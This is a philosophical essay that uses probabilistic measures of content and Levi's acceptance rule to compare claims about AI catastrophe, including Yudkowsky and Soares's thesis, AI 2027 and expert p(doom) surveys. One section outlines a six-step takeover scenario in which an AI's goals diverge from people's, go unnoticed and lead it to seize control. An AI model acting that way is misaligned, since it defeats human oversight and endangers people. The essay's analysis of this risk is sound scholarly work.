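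These weights are illustrative, as are the credences used with them below, and none of the four claims comes with such numbers.

"Extinction" and "no catastrophe" are equally informative because each excludes three of the four outcomes, while "some catastrophe" excludes only one. Someone who learned that "some catastrophe" was true would still not know whether to expect something like a terrible epidemic or extinction.

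Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is hard to place in the table because a technology can be normal in their sense and still kill people, as electricity does, or even cause a disaster. If their prediction excludes disempowerment and extinction but not a catastrophe from which people recover, it has 1 bit of information, half as much as "no catastrophe". That figure ignores their other predictions about AI because the question was only about the worst outcome.

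### The content of "if anyone builds it"

Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis needs a different partition because it does not cover worlds without superintelligence. We can give a weight of 1/2 to "nobody builds it" and 1/4 each to "someone builds it and everyone dies" and "someone builds it and people survive". Read as a material conditional, the thesis excludes only the last case, so its probability is 0.75, its cont is 0.25 and its inf is 0.415 bits. The inf of "someone builds it and everyone dies" is 2 bits.

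Once someone has built a superintelligence, "everyone dies" carries 1 bit of information, because it excludes half of the remaining weight. The thesis itself carries much less, because half of the total weight was on a world where no one builds a superintelligence, and the thesis is true there whatever a superintelligence would have done.

The conditions also affect how much the thesis excludes. Suppose half the weight on someone building a superintelligence goes to methods quite unlike today's. The thesis then excludes only survival after someone builds one by methods like today's, which has a weight of 1/8, and the thesis's inf falls to 0.19 bits. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote "anything remotely like", which makes the condition easier to meet, so the thesis excludes more and has a higher inf.

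Someone can also agree with the conditional simply because she doubts that anyone will build it. If her credence that someone builds it is 0.02, and she thinks death and survival would then be equally likely, her credence in the material conditional is 0.99. Yudkowsky and Soares clearly make the stronger claim that death is close to certain if someone builds it. A comparison of the two sides should therefore use each side's probability of death given building, which is only 0.5 for this person.

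The book and *AI as Normal Technology* do not contradict each other on the four outcomes. If nobody builds a superintelligence, AI may remain a normal technology and "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may also be true. The two sides could disagree about whether anyone will build one soon, or about what would happen if someone did, and a single figure for "doom" does not show which.

### A story in six steps

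A scenario such as *AI 2027* makes many claims at once. Suppose a simpler one has six steps: AI automates AI research, progress accelerates, rival states race each other, the AI's goals come apart from people's, nobody notices in time, and the AI takes control. If the steps are independent and each has a weight of 0.7, the whole scenario has a probability of

0.7⁶ ≈ 0.118

and an inf of −log₂ 0.118 ≈ 3.1 bits, or about 0.51 bits for each step. Its cont is 0.88.

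No step is improbable, but there is an 88 percent chance that at least one of them will not happen. Readers may overlook this, as most of Tversky and Kahneman's students did in the Linda problem. Adding a date also increases a scenario's content. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, who also helped write the scenario, gives a 25 percent chance that AI will be able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, and a 50 percent chance by 2034. If the first of the six steps had to happen by 2027 and so had a probability of 0.25, while the others stayed at 0.7, the scenario's probability would fall to 0.042 and its inf would rise to 4.6 bits.

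Assuming independence probably makes the scenario look less likely than it is. Once AI has automated AI research, faster progress is more likely, and that may lead to a race. If the first step has a probability of 0.7 and each later step 0.9 given the ones before it, the whole scenario has a probability of 0.41 and an inf of only 1.3 bits.

A low probability for one scenario is also weak evidence against its ending. Suppose there are three such routes to an AI takeover, mutually exclusive and each with a probability of 0.118. The probability of a takeover is then about 0.35, even though each route is improbable. A critic who has found the weak step in *AI 2027* still has to consider other routes to a takeover.

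### Why both sides need the same weights

Lifland recalled that the timeline of *AI 2027* was close to the median of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when they began writing. Kokotajlo then gave the date a probability of roughly one half, while Alexander gave something like it a probability of one in four. If each used his own credence to measure content, the same claim would contain about 1 bit for Kokotajlo and 2 bits for Alexander.

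People who disagree about catastrophe are much further apart. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, collected estimates of "p(doom)", the usual shorthand for the probability that AI destroys humanity. They range from the 99.99 percent of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, to the view of the AI pioneer Yann LeCun that it is much less likely than nuclear war. Less extreme figures are enough to show the problem:

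| Credence in doom | inf of "doom" (bits) | inf of "no doom" (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.15 | 3.32 |
| 1% | 6.64 | 0.01 |

If less probable claims are more informative, then for someone who gives AI catastrophe a 90 percent probability, the claim that it will happen is almost uninformative and the claim that it won't is highly informative. For someone who gives it 1 percent, the reverse is true. Each finds the other's claim more informative, and so could regard it as the bolder hypothesis. Their assessments differ only because they assign different probabilities.

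The comparison reverses in this way only when the two people are on opposite sides of 50 percent. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the worried group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. Both groups would find "existential catastrophe" more informative than its denial, but the claim carries 2.3 bits of information at the worried group's probability and 9.7 bits at the sceptics'.

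If both groups assign each answer an M of 1/2, each claim carries 1 bit of information for everyone, and the groups can argue about probability alone. They can choose such a measure without agreeing about the danger, but they must agree on which question to ask and how much information each answer would give. Levi's rule already requires M to be separate from the probability that a claim is true.

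### Levi's rule applied to the four outcomes

Suppose that a researcher has credences of 0.80 in no catastrophe, 0.12 in catastrophe only, 0.05 in permanent disempowerment and 0.03 in extinction. With an M of 1/4 for each, she rejects an outcome when her credence in it is below q/4. Her main options have these values of Q(A) − qM(A):

| Strongest claim accepted | q = 1 | q = 0.4 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
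| No catastrophe | **0.55** | 0.70 | 0.775 |
| None or catastrophe only | 0.42 | **0.72** | 0.87 |
| No extinction | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.895 |
| One of the four | 0 | 0.60 | **0.90** |
| Some catastrophe | −0.55 | −0.10 | 0.125 |
| Extinction | −0.22 | −0.07 | 0.005 |

At q = 1, the bar is 0.25 and she accepts that there will be no catastrophe. At q = 0.4, the bar is 0.1, so she rules out disempowerment and extinction but not a catastrophe from which people recover. At q = 0.1, the bar is 0.025 and she suspends judgment. She rules out extinction once her boldness, q, exceeds 0.12, disempowerment once it exceeds 0.2, and a recoverable catastrophe once it exceeds 0.48.

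The verdict at q = 0.4 holds for one application of the rule. If she applies the rule again, her credences are 0.87 in no catastrophe and 0.13 in catastrophe only, each with an M of 1/2. The threshold for ruling out a hypothesis has risen to 0.2, so she now rules out the catastrophe as well.

Her answer also depends on how finely she divides the outcomes. She might split "no catastrophe" into six cells, according to whether AI progress has been slow, moderate or rapid and whether a government has restricted the release of an AI system. If the six cells are equally likely, she gives each a credence of 0.133. With an equal M for all nine cells, the bar at q = 1 is 1/9, or 0.111. "Catastrophe only" has a credence of 0.12, so she does not reject it. She now accepts "none or catastrophe only" where before she accepted "no catastrophe", even though she has learned nothing new about AI.

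If she divides the old M of 1/4 among the six cells, each gets 1/24. The bar for "catastrophe only" stays at 0.25, and she accepts "no catastrophe" as before. This is better if she subdivided the outcome only for convenience. Equal values may be reasonable if she now wants to know which of the nine futures will come about, which is a different question.

Listing many ways for humanity to die out can have an unexpected result. Suppose the researcher divides extinction into six equally likely causes and gives all nine cells the same M. Together the six causes have an M of 2/3, which makes "extinction" less informative than "no catastrophe". She still rejects all six at q = 1, because each has a credence of only 0.005. The lower threshold saves only catastrophe from rejection, as it did when she divided the good outcome.

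### What experts expect

The newest estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median estimates for a smaller disaster, and Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, gives the overall medians for a global disaster.

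| What AI causes | By | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% | 70% |
| Deaths of a tenth of humanity | 2050 | 2% | 0.88% |
| Deaths of a tenth of humanity | 2100 | 5% | 2.4% |

A disaster that kills a tenth of humanity also kills at least 50 people, so the claim that AI will cause the larger disaster entails the claim that it will cause the smaller one, and must be less probable. The experts consider it about 30 times less probable. "AI will cause some catastrophe" could therefore be a safe prediction or a daring one, depending on what the speaker counts as a catastrophe.

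Other surveys use a different threshold for catastrophe. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But a catastrophe could be a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The Institute's experts put the chance of a tenth of humanity dying by 2030 at 0.3 percent, which doesn't contradict the study because they were answering a much narrower question.

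AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, asked them to estimate the probability of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The results appeared in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024, and only a tenth of those invited replied. Their answers varied widely. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reproduces the quartiles, which are 1, 10 and 25 percent, and some respondents were certain of disaster.

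Researchers gave 10 percent to a permanent loss, while the Institute's experts gave only 5 percent to a catastrophe that people might survive. This seems odd because a group's median for a narrower outcome can't exceed its median for a wider one if every member is consistent, but that rule doesn't apply across different groups. The researchers' question also had no deadline and included disempowerment, which need not kill anyone.

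Question wording and the choice of respondents can greatly affect survey results. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median answer to this question was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these results with answers from the audience at a Harvard event. Asked a similar question before the event began, the audience gave a mean answer of 50.5 percent. They had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject, and their question asked about "unimpeded" AI progress.

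The last figures to cover both catastrophe and extinction for the same groups and date come from a 2022 tournament that ended just before the release of ChatGPT. According to Big Think's *Will AI kill humanity by 2100?*, experts gave a 12 percent chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and a 3 percent chance that it would cause extinction by then. Superforecasters gave 2.13 percent and 0.38 percent.

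Individual estimates are harder still to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two alongside Hubinger's. It puts Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at about 50 percent for extinction, with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If he thought there was an even chance of neither happening, and saw no danger otherwise, his unconditional figure would be 35 percent. His 70 percent is therefore not directly comparable with the other estimates of 50 and 10 percent, because it is conditional.

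The Institute's experts also gave conditional estimates, putting the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent if progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. Suppose an inquirer asks only whether such a catastrophe will happen and gives "yes" and "no" an M of 1/2 each. She rules out catastrophe when her boldness, q, exceeds twice her credence in it. At q = 0.15, she would rule it out if she adopted the overall estimate of 5 percent or the slow-progress estimate, but not if she believed that progress will be rapid. Much of the argument over whether to accept "no catastrophe" is therefore about how fast AI will improve.

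The illustrative credences are more pessimistic than the panel's about mass death. They give at least 0.15 to AI killing a tenth of humanity, three times the experts' median. A second researcher could bring them closer by lowering "catastrophe only" from 0.12 to 0.02 and raising "no catastrophe" to 0.90. At q = 0.4 she would accept "no catastrophe" at once, where the original researcher also left "catastrophe only" open. At q = 0.1 she would rule out "catastrophe only" but keep "disempowerment" and "extinction" open. This strange combination is possible because Levi's rule treats the four outcomes as separate answers and doesn't take into account which is worse.

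### How far to trust the probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone should use these figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a probability is not authoritative by itself and that no validated model supports the estimates of existential risk. They approve of quantitative forecasts in general, and Narayanan advises the Institute's panel. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to develop neural networks, called 10 percent "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

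A rule of acceptance lets a person check where an error in her estimates would matter, though it can't correct the error. If the researcher trusts her total of 20 percent for the three bad outcomes but not the way she divided it, her verdict at q = 1 holds however she divides it, since none of the three could exceed 0.20 and the threshold is 0.25. At q = 0.1 the threshold is 0.025, and lowering extinction from 0.03 to 0.02 would make her rule it out. The cautious verdict therefore depends on a difference of one percentage point that few people would claim to be able to judge, even though it might seem the less demanding of the two.

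Worryingly, the bold verdict is insensitive because at q = 1 she would still accept "no catastrophe" even if her credence were only 0.28 in the good outcome and 0.24 in each of the bad ones.

### Accepting "no catastrophe" and preparing for one

At q = 1, the researcher has accepted "no catastrophe" because it answers her question well. She has not shown that a 20 percent risk is too small to act on. Suppose that a safety measure costs 1 unit and would halve the risk, and that any of the three bad outcomes would cost at least 100. The measure is expected to save at least

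0.10 × 100 = 10 units,

so it is worth buying many times over. Boldness and M appear nowhere in this calculation, because they belong to epistemic utility, which Hempel separated from the practical kind.

Even the lowest estimates can justify considerable effort to reduce the risk. The superforecasters' median for 2030 was 0.1 percent. With about 8 billion people alive, a 0.1 percent chance of losing a tenth of them amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. The Bloomberg article summarised by Insider.gr notes that people go to great lengths to avoid risks that are far less likely and far less harmful. According to IDM, many risk management frameworks treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. The researcher's 20 percent is below that limit if the risk is spread evenly over the rest of the century, at about 1.5 percent every five years, but it may not be spread evenly.

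Levi's own theory makes this separation hard to maintain, because his inquirer also acts on what she accepts. Once she accepts "no catastrophe", the safety measure looks like a waste of 1 unit. To avoid this, she would have to be cautious enough never to rule out a risk worth insuring against. With the four outcomes and equal M, keeping open an outcome with a credence of 0.001 requires a boldness of no more than 0.004. An inquirer that cautious will accept very little about the future of AI, and in practice she will be working with probabilities, as Jeffrey recommended.

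Maher's kind of acceptance causes less trouble because it leaves credences unchanged. An economist who studies wages in 2060 can assume that humanity will still exist then, since her question has no answer otherwise. She can also vote for a safety law because of the 20 percent chance of catastrophe. On Levi's strict view, she has only made a working assumption, which is enough for her research.

Another reason not to relax after accepting "no catastrophe" is that some of the low estimates partly depend on people taking precautions. Some forecasters on the Institute's panel expected early disasters to lead governments to impose protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. If governments did nothing because of those forecasters' estimates, the estimates would no longer apply.

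### Severity and tests

"Extinction" and "no catastrophe" both have 2 bits, so bits don't measure how bad an outcome would be. A claim that almost nobody has a reason to care about can have far more. For example, "The next three AI-related power cuts will begin on a Monday, a Thursday and a Friday" has 8.4 bits, because it picks out one of 343 equally weighted sequences of days.

Severity belongs in the calculation about the safety measure, where it can justify a precaution without making anybody believe that the worst will happen. Levi lets inquirers decide which information is valuable, so the researcher could also build severity into M, but this can lead her to believe in a danger against her own evidence. Suppose she values news of disaster most, and so gives each of the three bad outcomes an M of 0.05 and "no catastrophe" an M of 0.85. With her original credences and q = 1, she rejects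 "no catastrophe", because 0.80 is below 0.85, and she also rejects extinction. She therefore accepts that there will be a catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, although her credence in this is only 0.17.

Popper expected claims with more content to be more testable, but the claims about AI show that this can fail when the tests arrive late or nobody is left to read the result. "No catastrophe by 2100" could be proved false on any day before then, but nobody can confirm it until the end of the century. "Extinction by 2100" also has 2 bits of content, and people could find out that it was false, but nobody would be alive to confirm it if it were true. Harford notes that setting a deadline and waiting, the usual way to check a forecast, is not wholly satisfactory when the forecast is the death of all humans.

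He describes a partial remedy from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. In Tetlock's new project, AI systems estimate the chance of disasters of many sizes, from a thousand deaths to the death of a tenth of humanity. They put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at less than 0.5 percent by 2030 and less than 5 percent by 2050. Observers can check the forecasts of smaller disasters within a few years, and a forecaster's record on those may indicate how far to trust the same forecaster on larger ones. This inference is uncertain, because skill at forecasting accidents may not carry over to events that have never happened.

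*AI 2027* is easier to test than the other three claims because a reader can compare its dated steps with events year by year. A missed date refutes the scenario as written, but it is much weaker evidence against the claim that AI will eventually do what the scenario describes, because that claim has less content and no deadline. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction concerns "the foreseeable future", so a critic would need them to say when that period ends before testing it.

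Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis has no date either, and no observation can refute it until someone builds a superintelligence. The decisive test would be to build one by present methods and see whether anyone survives. The more probable a person thinks the thesis is, the stronger her reason to prevent that test.
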